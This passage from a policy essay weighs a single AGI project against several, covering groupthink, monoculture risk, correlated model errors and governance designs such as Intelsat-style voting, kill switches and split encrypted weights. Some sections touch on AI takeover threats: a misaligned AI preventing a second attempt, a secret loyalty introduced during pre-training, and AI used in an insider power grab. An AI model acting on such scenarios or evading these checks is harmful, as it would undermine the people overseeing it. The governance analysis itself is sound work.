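Such measures may fail if the staff mainly want to protect their good opinion of the group. Turner and Pratkanis (1994), in *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*, suggest reducing the pressure to protect that opinion as well as encouraging debate. In one experiment that Esser reviews, cohesive groups under threat of embarrassment made better decisions when they had an excuse ready in case they did badly. An AGI project could do something similar by deciding in advance which test results would make it stop, so that stopping would not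 mean admitting that someone had made a mistake.

### Whether separate companies disagree enough

Keeping several companies helps with groupthink only if their staff think differently, and there are reasons to doubt this. Researchers move between the companies and read the same papers. Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic in 2021. People who think it's too soon for anyone to build AGI mostly don't apply for jobs at companies trying to build it, so these companies also select for people who believe in building it, though nobody planned this. All of the companies would lose money if they decided that trying to build AGI was a mistake.

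The companies disagree about important decisions. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms but OpenAI made a deal, and Google kept releasing models while the other two delayed training theirs. Five companies may therefore correct one another's mistakes about how to build AGI and still all be wrong about whether to build it.

Competition doesn't guarantee that managers listen to their own staff. The OpenAI employees who warned about weak security were more outspoken than Schlesinger was in Kennedy's meetings, but some of them concluded that management cared more about competition than security. A single project would remove that reason for ignoring such warnings.

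A single project would also remove dissenters' best option, leaving. Anthropic exists because people who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders could raise money and try another approach. A researcher who resigned from the only AGI project over a safety dispute would have no comparable employer to join, and secrecy laws might prevent her from telling anyone why she left.

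## The risk of relying on one technical approach

A project could hire sincere dissenters, listen to them, and still stake everything on one technical approach. That would be a monoculture, in which one flaw affects everything at once, just as a single disease can wipe out a field of identical plants. This risk differs from groupthink because it comes from what people depend on rather than how they reach decisions. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks were affected together because they all ran the same software, regardless of whether they agreed on anything else.

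A single AGI project could create a monoculture in the wider world, by supplying everybody with copies of one model, or in research, by pursuing only one way to align AI. The argument about research goes like this:

1. Nobody knows yet which approach to alignment will work.
2. A single project would pursue fewer approaches than several projects would.
3. One working approach would be enough to protect everyone.
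4. A merger therefore makes a disaster more likely.

### Nelson's argument for parallel research

The classic case for trying several approaches at once is about aircraft. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that the US Air Force could gain by running parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages of a development programme. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells Nelson's 1961 example of an air force that wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Tests have a 40% chance of showing that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of showing that it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force then finishes one design, choosing a good one if it has any.

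| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three prototypes at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

A second prototype raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64%, so it saves both time and money. A third costs slightly more than it saves, but it is worth building if each month of delay costs $1 million.

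Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the last strategy in the table, which is to build prototypes one at a time and stop at the first good one. This strategy is the cheapest and the slowest, so the main benefit of parallel research is speed. A single AGI project without rivals might therefore prefer to try one approach after another, especially if it had the ten or more extra years that Yudkowsky imagined for his global project. But while a poor prototype only costs the air force money, a powerful AI with the wrong goals might prevent a second attempt.

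Nelson thought parallel projects were most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which alternative was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. Solving alignment would be a large advance and researchers disagree about how to do it, but the cost of a prototype depends on what they need to test. They can try many methods cheaply on small models, but some flaws may appear only in the most capable ones, which are extremely expensive to train. The leaders of a merged project that pooled the West's computing power to stay ahead would be tempted to use most of it on one very large model.

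### How a community settles too early

Researchers can also abandon a good approach because early evidence misleads them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2009) uses the history of peptic ulcers as an example. In the early twentieth century, scientists debated whether stomach acid or bacteria caused ulcers. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) describes how a flawed but influential 1954 study convinced scientists that bacteria could not live in the stomach. The acid theory then prevailed until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall published contrary evidence in 1983.

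Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain Zollman's mathematical model with a story about doctors. An old drug works half the time. A new one works slightly more often, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, sees how her patients do, hears the results of colleagues she is in touch with, and updates her opinion by the rules of probability. Only patients on the new drug provide new information. If a run of bad luck persuades every doctor to return to the old drug, nobody tests the new one again, so the mistake is never corrected.

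In Zollman's simulations, doctors who heard from all their colleagues made this mistake more often than doctors who heard from only two, because unlucky results influenced everyone at once. Doctors with fewer contacts took longer to agree but were more likely to be right.

This result depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Zollman's new drug worked 50.1% of the time. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran his model with a drug that worked 51% of the time, having fewer contacts improved the chance of success by only about two percentage points. At 53% it made no difference. They advise against reducing communication as a general policy, since communities usually can't tell how hard their problem is. Across the models, though, a community does better if it keeps testing several options for a while before it agrees. Alignment is probably a hard problem in this sense, because experiments on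 today's AI models provide only indirect evidence about AGI.

Competition between secretive companies can keep several approaches in use, since the companies can't easily copy one another. But it may preserve their disagreement for too long. Zollman found that limited information or extreme initial beliefs could each preserve disagreement long enough to be useful, but that a community with both never converged on the truth. Similarly, if AI companies hide their methods and are each convinced of their own, one might find a safe method that the others never adopt. A merged project could compare all the results and choose the best method, provided it didn't choose too soon.

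### The Manhattan Project's parallel routes

One organisation can also pursue several approaches. In May 1942 the American atomic programme was considering five ways to produce material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. It supported all five at first, and four reached production, according to Scherer. The programme changed its view of which was most promising several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 one of its two favourites was the centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it as a gas. The engineering proved too difficult, and the programme cancelled the production plant in November 1942. If it had backed only the centrifuge, it would probably have had no uranium bomb by 1945.

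The bomb's design had to change even more sharply. The Los Alamos laboratory planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another inside a gun. In spring 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from a reactor underwent spontaneous fission far more often than the earlier samples had. The pieces would start reacting before they came together, and the bomb would fizzle. In July the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had proposed implosion in 1943 and worked on it with a small group, although senior colleagues doubted it, so the laboratory already had more than a year of work on implosion when it gave up the gun. It tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945.

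The programme kept pursuing these routes partly because its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so they cared more about delay than cost. James Conant, one of them, warned in 1942 that dropping some of the methods could mean unknowingly keeping a slower one. The main methods also had the support of eminent scientists with their own laboratories, such as Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and Harold Urey at Columbia.

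Even the Manhattan Project, the best-known example of a single project, benefited from work outside it. Its plans left out thermal diffusion, which separates uranium using the temperature difference between a hot and a cold surface, but the method survived because the Navy was developing it separately. In 1944, when the project's own plants were behind schedule, Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, learned how far the Navy had got. General Groves had a thermal diffusion plant built within months, and it supplied slightly enriched uranium to the project's electromagnetic plant.

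A closed AGI project might have the same urgency and as much money. But under Yudkowsky's requirements, few of its staff would support rival approaches. The technical lead could also end any of those approaches, whereas a rival company can continue for as long as somebody funds it.

Testing would also be harder. People who had already spent a year on the plutonium gun changed their minds when they saw Segrè's measurements. Nobody has a test as decisive for whether an alignment method will fail in a much more capable model, so a lead who believed in his method could explain away bad results for longer. A closed project could still fund several small teams, as Los Alamos did, and protect them from early cancellation, but it would have to decide to do this before it knew which team it would need.

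### Whether different companies make different mistakes

Keeping several companies doesn't prevent a monoculture if they all share the same flaws. Kleinberg and Raghavan study what happens when many decision-makers use the same algorithm in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

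If two firms rank job candidates with the same algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With a separate ranking, its first choice might be someone else, whom it could still hire. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is on average better than the second. They also assume that a firm does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. They prove that, for some levels of accuracy, each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it. This can happen without an unexpected shock. If the algorithm is accurate enough, however, sharing it is better.

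The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on this loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. This finding is reassuring for hiring, where a bad choice leaves a firm with one poor employee, but not for AI systems whose shared flaw could kill people everywhere.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. They used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and another with 349 models answering 12,032. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

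Sharing a developer explained only a little of this agreement, raising it by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger one, after allowing for other differences. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate applicants' CVs for jobs, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, the share would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable.

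Models also agree on some questions because most of them pick the same tempting wrong answer. Raw agreement figures like 60% can therefore make models look more alike than they are. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares two models' agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answers.

Newer models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that decide which of two answers is better, a job developers give to AI when they train other AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs of answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always erred together. Hossain and colleagues convert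 this into an effective number of independent judges, where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Among six leading models, pairs from different companies had about the same correlation (0.42) as pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. The strongest models apparently share something that weaker ones don't, but Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause.

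Two other papers from 2026 report similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that when models estimated unknown quantities, 30 estimates from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, 30 estimates from one model would be equivalent to about 1.1, so using different models helped only a little.

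None of these studies measured flaws in alignment, and whether two models make the same mistakes doesn't show whether they share a dangerous goal. But similar data and training methods could produce both shared mistakes and shared goals. Companies also use AI models to check other models, and a checker from another company may miss the same faults as the developer's own model. Three leading companies probably amount to more than one independent attempt at alignment, but fewer than three.

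### Best shot or weakest link

Suppose each approach to alignment has a 30% chance of a fatal flaw, and three projects each choose one. There is a 50% chance that they have in effect made the same choice, so all three succeed or fail together. Otherwise, their flaws are independent.

- Chance that all three fail: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3^3 ≈ 16%
- Chance that at least one fails: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^3) ≈ 48%

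A single project fails 30% of the time. Running three projects instead of one nearly halves the danger if one success is enough to protect everyone, but raises it by more than half if one failure is enough to harm everyone.

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished weakest-link cases from best-shot cases. If each resident of a low island maintains part of the sea wall, they face a weakest-link case, because the lowest part determines whether everyone floods. If several batteries fire at a missile heading for a city, they face a best-shot case, because one hit saves everybody. The unilateralist's curse is a weakest-link problem in which the failure is an error of judgement.

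How much the projects have in common changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

| How often the three projects share an approach | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3% | 66% |
| Half the time | 16% | 48% |
| Always | 30% | 30% |

Someone who doesn't know which case applies can average the two. In this example, a single project is safer than three only if the chance that AGI is a weakest-link problem is above about 43%. That threshold doesn't depend on how often the projects share an approach, because sharing reduces the benefit and the harm of extra projects in the same proportion.

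A merger of Western companies would still leave at least one Chinese project. If three Western projects and one Chinese project have the same odds as before, the chance that at least one fails is about 53%. Merging the Western projects would reduce that chance to about 40%, not 30%.

A third possibility is that the first project to finish determines the outcome, as in MacAskill's account of the first AGI becoming a world government. Then only the winner's approach matters, so the danger is 30% whether there is one project or three, leaving aside the effects of racing.

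A single project could improve on all of these figures by developing three approaches itself and releasing only a system that passed its tests. If the tests were perfect, the project would lack a safe approach only when all three were flawed, which would happen 16% of the time. It would then know not to release anything. If the tests gave no useful information, it would choose at random and pick a flawed approach 30% of the time. But its teams might think more alike than separate companies do. If they shared an approach 80% of the time, the 16% would rise to about 25%.

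Whether AGI is a best-shot or a weakest-link problem depends largely on whether safe systems can stop a dangerous one before it does irreversible harm. If a dangerous system can release an engineered disease faster than anyone can make a vaccine, a single failure may cause a catastrophe. If safe systems can contain it, one project that builds a safe system early enough may prevent the catastrophe even if other projects fail.

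People also need to recognise which approach has worked, and this can be hard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model (90.5%). People choosing among three alignment methods, only one of them safe, could similarly fail to identify the safe one.

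Yudkowsky argues for a single veto point because he thinks safety depends on the least careful AGI project. Elon Musk and Sam Altman took nearly the opposite view when they launched OpenAI in 2015, arguing that spreading AI widely was the best protection. Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor.

Bensinger's wish for hundreds of approaches to alignment is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because a failed idea does little harm while researchers are testing it on weak models, and one good idea could help everyone. The danger comes when several projects run systems that could cause a catastrophe. So even on Yudkowsky's assumptions, the case for a single project applies to building and running the most dangerous systems, and much less to research on making them safe.

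## Designs meant to limit the project's power

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that researchers work on making either a single project or several projects go better, rather than on making a single project more likely. They also ask how well a single project could use checks and balances. Anyone who proposes such checks has to explain what would stop the project from ignoring them once it became powerful.

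### Promises that a stronger project could break

A charter that limits the project's power faces what political scientists call a commitment problem. People can promise something that is in their interest now but may not be later, when nobody can enforce the promise. A new project has good reason to accept a strict charter because it needs chips, money and permission. But if it then gains a decisive strategic advantage, MacAskill writes for Forethought, the project itself chooses whether to give up any power.

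For example, suppose breaking the charter would be worth 10 units to the project's leaders, and there is a 50% chance that other countries would respond with a penalty of 30 units. The expected penalty is 15, so the leaders obey. A year later, the project's new technology has reduced the worst possible penalty to 6. The expected penalty is now 3, so the leaders break the charter, even though its text and their characters haven't changed.

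Other countries can foresee this, which gives them a reason to stay out of the project or to attack it while they still can. The political scientist James Fearon used similar reasoning in 1995 to explain why a state may start a war against a rising rival that can't credibly promise restraint. A check that the project could not escape would therefore make the project safer for everyone else and less likely to provoke an attack.

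A written rule limits the project only if its leaders choose to obey it or someone more powerful forces them to. Companies obey court orders today because the state can enforce them by force. An enforceable check gives outsiders control over something the project needs, such as a key that decrypts the model weights.

Some enforceable checks work too slowly. If the Netherlands and Japan stopped supplying chipmaking equipment, the project would still have all its existing chips. In the earlier example of automated research, the leader's capability doubled every two months. An embargo that took a year to hurt such a project would do so only after six doublings, when its AI was 64 times as capable. A switch that turned off the project's data centres would work at once, but only if its holder noticed the breach and was willing to act.

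Five proposals are meant to provide the benefits of coordination with less danger. They differ in who could block the project, who would authorise it, whether dissent and rival approaches would survive, and how much protection against racing and theft would remain.

### A project that only does pre-training

Davidson has suggested a single project that would only pre-train models and assess them for catastrophic risks. It could also do some post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, but only to support those two tasks, for example by building AI agents to help with its research. The law would ban the project from doing anything else, and monitors would watch it closely. More than five private companies would adapt the models, turn them into products, sell access and check that each use was safe.

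The project could not charge monopoly prices to the public or use its AI and profits to lobby politicians. Western companies would still compete to sell better products, but they would no longer race to train the largest model, because only the project could increase the computing power used for pre-training.

The weakness is that the project would still have AI agents that do AI research, the activity most likely to produce a decisive advantage. The ban would deprive the project of customers and revenue, but that would matter less if its AI could get what the project needed in other ways. Davidson himself says more work is needed to see whether such limits would hold.

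These limits would be stronger if the companies had their own copies of the model's weights. If the companies could only use the model over a network, the project could disconnect them. With copies, they could keep using a model almost as good as the project's without its permission. But every copy is another target for thieves, who could steal from the least secure company.

Under this design, companies could still use different post-training methods, but every product would come from the same pre-trained model. A flaw or secret loyalty introduced during pre-training could spread to all of them. Companies with the weights could at least look for it, which nobody outside a fully closed project could do.

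### How Intelsat shared control

MacAskill's model for an international project is Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. In 1962 the US Congress created a company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a global satellite network. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build it. Members invested in the network, paid to use the satellites and received a return. By 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

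Votes depended on each country's expected use of the satellites. The United States started with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% from other members, so some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, launches and a few other matters, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, enough to pass these decisions with the United States, so the Europeans could only delay them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

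The United States had accepted that members would later negotiate permanent agreements. These took effect in 1973, capping the US share of the votes at 40% and beginning to move management away from COMSAT, so a dominant country kept its promise to share power.

This is encouraging, but accepting limits on its power was much easier for the United States than it would be for an AGI project. The United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and that lead would never have let it overrule all its allies. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its dominance in AI were growing.

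### MacAskill's votes and kill switches

Under MacAskill's plan, described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries would have real influence over a few decisions and the United States would make the rest. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but he leaves it out to improve the chance that China joins later.

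Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. They would accept inspections to check that such a model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Countries that did not join but obeyed the limit would get restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

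The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, but companies that bought shares would have no vote.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a major decision.

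MacAskill's draft treaty, also published by Forethought, leaves out the condition about founding members. Without it, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty, if shares owned by companies don't count towards the total and companies buy all 23%. The United States would then have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%.

Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision. The other members would have at most 48% of the votes under the ordinary count, so they could never enforce it against the United States, the member most able to break it. These are flaws in the drafting rather than in the idea, and MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong. A better treaty could exclude the accused member from the vote, but the others still couldn't enforce it if that member controlled the data centres.

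He therefore adds physical checks. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them so that decrypting them required at least six of the nine founding members.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* mentions one way to do this, Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives one point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret. A curve of a higher degree works the same way but takes more points to determine, so the project could choose one that takes six.

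Splitting the weights protects them only in storage. A data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, and a government whose soldiers occupied the building could try to copy the weights from the machines. A kill switch would be more useful in that case, but it could also cause needless shutdowns. If each of the nine governments had a 2% chance per year of using the switch by mistake or as a bargaining threat, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 17% per year. Requiring any two governments to act together would reduce that to about 1%, but one government could then no longer stop a seizure alone.

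MacAskill admits that the United States could plausibly refuse the kill switches. He credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder alternative, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. This would be a weaker check, because if the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them, the United States would still have the other half, and the allies would have lost their best means of competing with it.

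The draft treaty's arrangements are also interim. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. At Intelsat, the same approach helped the weaker members because the American lead was shrinking. After AGI, it could hurt weaker members, since five years might be long enough for one country to become too strong to need an agreement.

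Critics also worry that an international project would spread the technology. One reply in the discussion below *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* is that members would not have to share everything the way Intelsat's members did, and could be required to meet strict security standards. Countries inside the project would also have less reason to build frontier AI themselves or to publish it.

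MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own improvement only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment because their customers want reliable products. If he is right on either point, there is less need for a monopoly.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. A project should be legitimate, meaning that people widely accept it as fair and share in its benefits. It should be secure, meaning hard to steal from, and safe, meaning that it releases AI only after rigorous testing. It should also be non-adversarial, meaning that it avoids a harmful race, and peaceful, meaning that it is unlikely to provoke a war. It should be hard for its owners to misuse, especially against their own democracies, and it should be feasible, with a realistic chance of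 happening.

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
| Non-adversarial, peaceful and hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project ranks first on five properties but last on feasibility. A ranking can't show how large the differences are, and a small gain in safety would not matter if nobody adopted the plan. The ranking also leaves out the alternative that Hadshar and Davidson find more attractive, in which several companies develop AGI under strict common regulation.

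Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies and the companies. He doubts that the partners would decide by vote. The allies and companies could complain or leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.

An ally's threat to leave would be serious at the start. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, and Belfield thinks the allies could use them in a project of their own, though only as a second-best option. But he notes that the East Asian countries rely on the United States for their defence against China, and he suggests putting the partnership's data centres in the United States, guarded by American security services. An ally that left would stop supplying chips, but the ones it had already delivered would stay in the United States.

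The partnership would grow in stages, which offers some protection. It would begin with a pilot, and members would then decide every year or two whether to pay for the next generation of chips and the next training run. They could refuse if the United States had broken its word in the previous round. Small, repeated payments are a common way to deal with commitment problems, and builders, for example, are often paid as work progresses. This works here as long as each new model needs the partners' money or equipment.

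Belfield's plan for controlling the chip trade includes a stronger check. Manufacturers could build chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. In the partnership, this would let members who would otherwise only be consulted veto a run. Engineers would first have to develop the hardware and build it into new generations of chips, so it can't restrain a project that starts with today's chips.

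Belfield would not ban rival developers. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership, which could later pass them on to licensed companies. Other approaches would therefore continue on a smaller scale, about a generation behind. Belfield accepts that the number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one, and that a uniform approach to pre-training could have unintended consequences.

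Having more partners should also make the project less frightening to China. A president could secretly order a surprise attack using AI from a national project, but secrecy would be harder if several governments and companies had to agree. However, more people would be able to leak or steal information. Belfield compares the partnership with the American-led F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and received limited access. He adds that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

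### A worldwide monopoly

MAGIC, a consortium whose members would ban all other development of advanced AI, is the most far-reaching of these designs. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Narrow AI would stay legal, and the member countries would share the benefits. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone else may use for training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft of the agreement such a cap would require.

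If every capable country joined and obeyed, the race would end. The consortium would also have authority from many more governments than a project of any other design, although some of those governments would be undemocratic. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether countries would agree to the ban and what rules could enforce it.

The commitment problem is worst here, because the ban removes everyone who might build something comparable and use it to resist the consortium. Members could still control its electricity, buildings and chip supply, but they would have to set up those controls deliberately, since no rivals would be left to limit its power without anyone planning it. *Taking control* promises the world democratic oversight of the most dangerous AI. With strict limits on who may enter or see the work, that oversight would depend on a few cleared representatives, much as it did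 when Congress funded the atomic bomb.

The cap would also have to keep falling. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, after three years a model trained with 10^27 operations would be as capable as one that would originally have needed 8 × 10^27. As the cap fell, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres. They would also have to find projects in countries that had never signed the agreement.

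### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments considered a similar monopoly for atomic energy in 1946. That March, a committee advising the US State Department proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous stages of the work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and would still have plants on theirs. MacAskill's plan to put half of his project's computing power outside the United States follows the same logic.

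The financier Bernard Baruch presented an American version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

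Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first. Baruch's proposal would have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme before the Americans disarmed, while Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before the Soviet Union admitted inspectors. A better order of steps might not have saved the plan, however, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb and his spies had already obtained American designs.

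China would face a similar choice if an American-led project asked it to stop developing AGI in return for a later share of the benefits. Intelsat was much easier to accept because no country had to give up a weapon or trust the organisation with its survival. Governments that see AGI mainly as a valuable industry may join a common project, while those that think it will decide who rules the world are more likely to behave as they did in 1946.

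### Spreading ownership instead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes Open Global Investment, a model in which one or more companies would develop AGI and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. It would not require a single project. The companies would strengthen their internal governance, offer investors some protection against expropriation, and follow rules set by their home country's government, perhaps in partnership with it. Countries could add international agreements where useful and feasible. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect, but considers it more inclusive and practical than plans based on the Manhattan Project, Intelsat or CERN, the European physics laboratory, especially if AGI arrives soon.

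Investors in many countries can already buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. A foreign pension fund that owns part of an AGI company profits if the company succeeds, so the fund's home government has less reason to sabotage the company.

A share in the profits doesn't give anyone much control. Founders who own 10% of a company can hold about 53% of the votes if each of their shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carries one. Even without this arrangement, millions of small investors would find it hard to organise against a manager who held the most powerful technology in the world.

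Expropriation is another commitment problem. The home government could promise investors never to seize the company, then seize it when AGI became decisive for national security. American investors would lose money too, which might discourage a seizure, but a government that expected world dominance could easily afford to compensate them. The model therefore relies on the home government to restrain itself as well as the companies.

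This design leaves more room for dissent and rival approaches, because several companies could keep working in different ways. But it does little to slow the race between them or secure their model weights unless the home government requires both. It also bases authority on votes roughly proportional to money, rather than giving each person an equal vote.

### Boards, pauses and the option to abandon AGI

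A project's internal rules also matter, whoever owns it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the US government could make a centralised AGI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development.

Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions the project would have to follow. Staff would have to present evidence that the next step was safe before and after pre-training a model, before using it internally, and before giving it further access to data or other systems. The project could continue only if a large majority of the board agreed.

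Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board in roughly the same way as the one that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. If four of five votes were needed to proceed, any two members could stop the project, and the president's party could not approve a step alone. This protection would disappear if the president could dismiss members who voted against him.

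Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run at once through a designated colleague. Senior staff would review the reasons within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from higher up. If each of 1,000 staff had a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one would be 63%. An hour's halt would do little harm, whereas one mistaken decision to continue might be irreversible, so it makes sense to let one person stop a dangerous run but require many to approve it. She would limit how long one person can halt the work, because a saboteur could misuse this power.

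For slower disagreements, she proposes a dissent channel modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel from outside the objector's chain of command would have to resolve the dispute, and a representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous. The project would also give each safety approach its own team. These measures address some of the conditions for groupthink, although a panel whose members share the same assumptions might still reject a correct objection.

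Hastings-Woodhouse's most unusual recommendation is that the project keep the option of abandoning its goal. If the evidence showed that nobody could build AGI safely in time, the project's leaders would instead negotiate limits with other countries. A separate team at a national laboratory would prepare for this by developing ways to verify that countries were obeying them. She thinks her rules would probably delay AGI, because researchers can't yet provide convincing evidence that very advanced models are safe.

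She leaves the wider danger of concentrated power out of her proposals. The board would judge only technical safety, not how the government used the AI, so it could approve a reliable system that the president then used to stay in office. She does want emergency plans for an attempted power grab by insiders, including shutting the system down or calling in the military. Neither would help much if the plotters already commanded the military, or if the AI could defend them against it.

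### How the designs compare

The table assumes that each proposal works as intended at the start. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules could apply to any of the government projects.

| Design | Who could block the project | Who authorises it | Dissent and rival approaches | Racing and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training project | Monitors, and companies if they hold the weights | One national legislature | Survive in products and post-training, but not in pre-training | Ends the Western race in pre-training; more copies to steal |
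| MacAskill's international project | The US alone, or four other founders on major decisions | Nine founding governments, with the US dominant | Survive if it hires several companies | Large lead over outsiders; more countries to secure |
| Belfield's partnership | The US; allies mainly by withholding money and chips | The US and allied democracies | Survive on older chips | Clear lead over China; security close to a national project's |
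| MAGIC | Its members, if they control its chips and buildings | All governments that sign | Mostly confined to the consortium | Strongest if everyone joins; weak against countries that refuse |
| Open Global Investment | The home government, and to some extent shareholders | Investors and the home government | Survive best | Little improvement without regulation |

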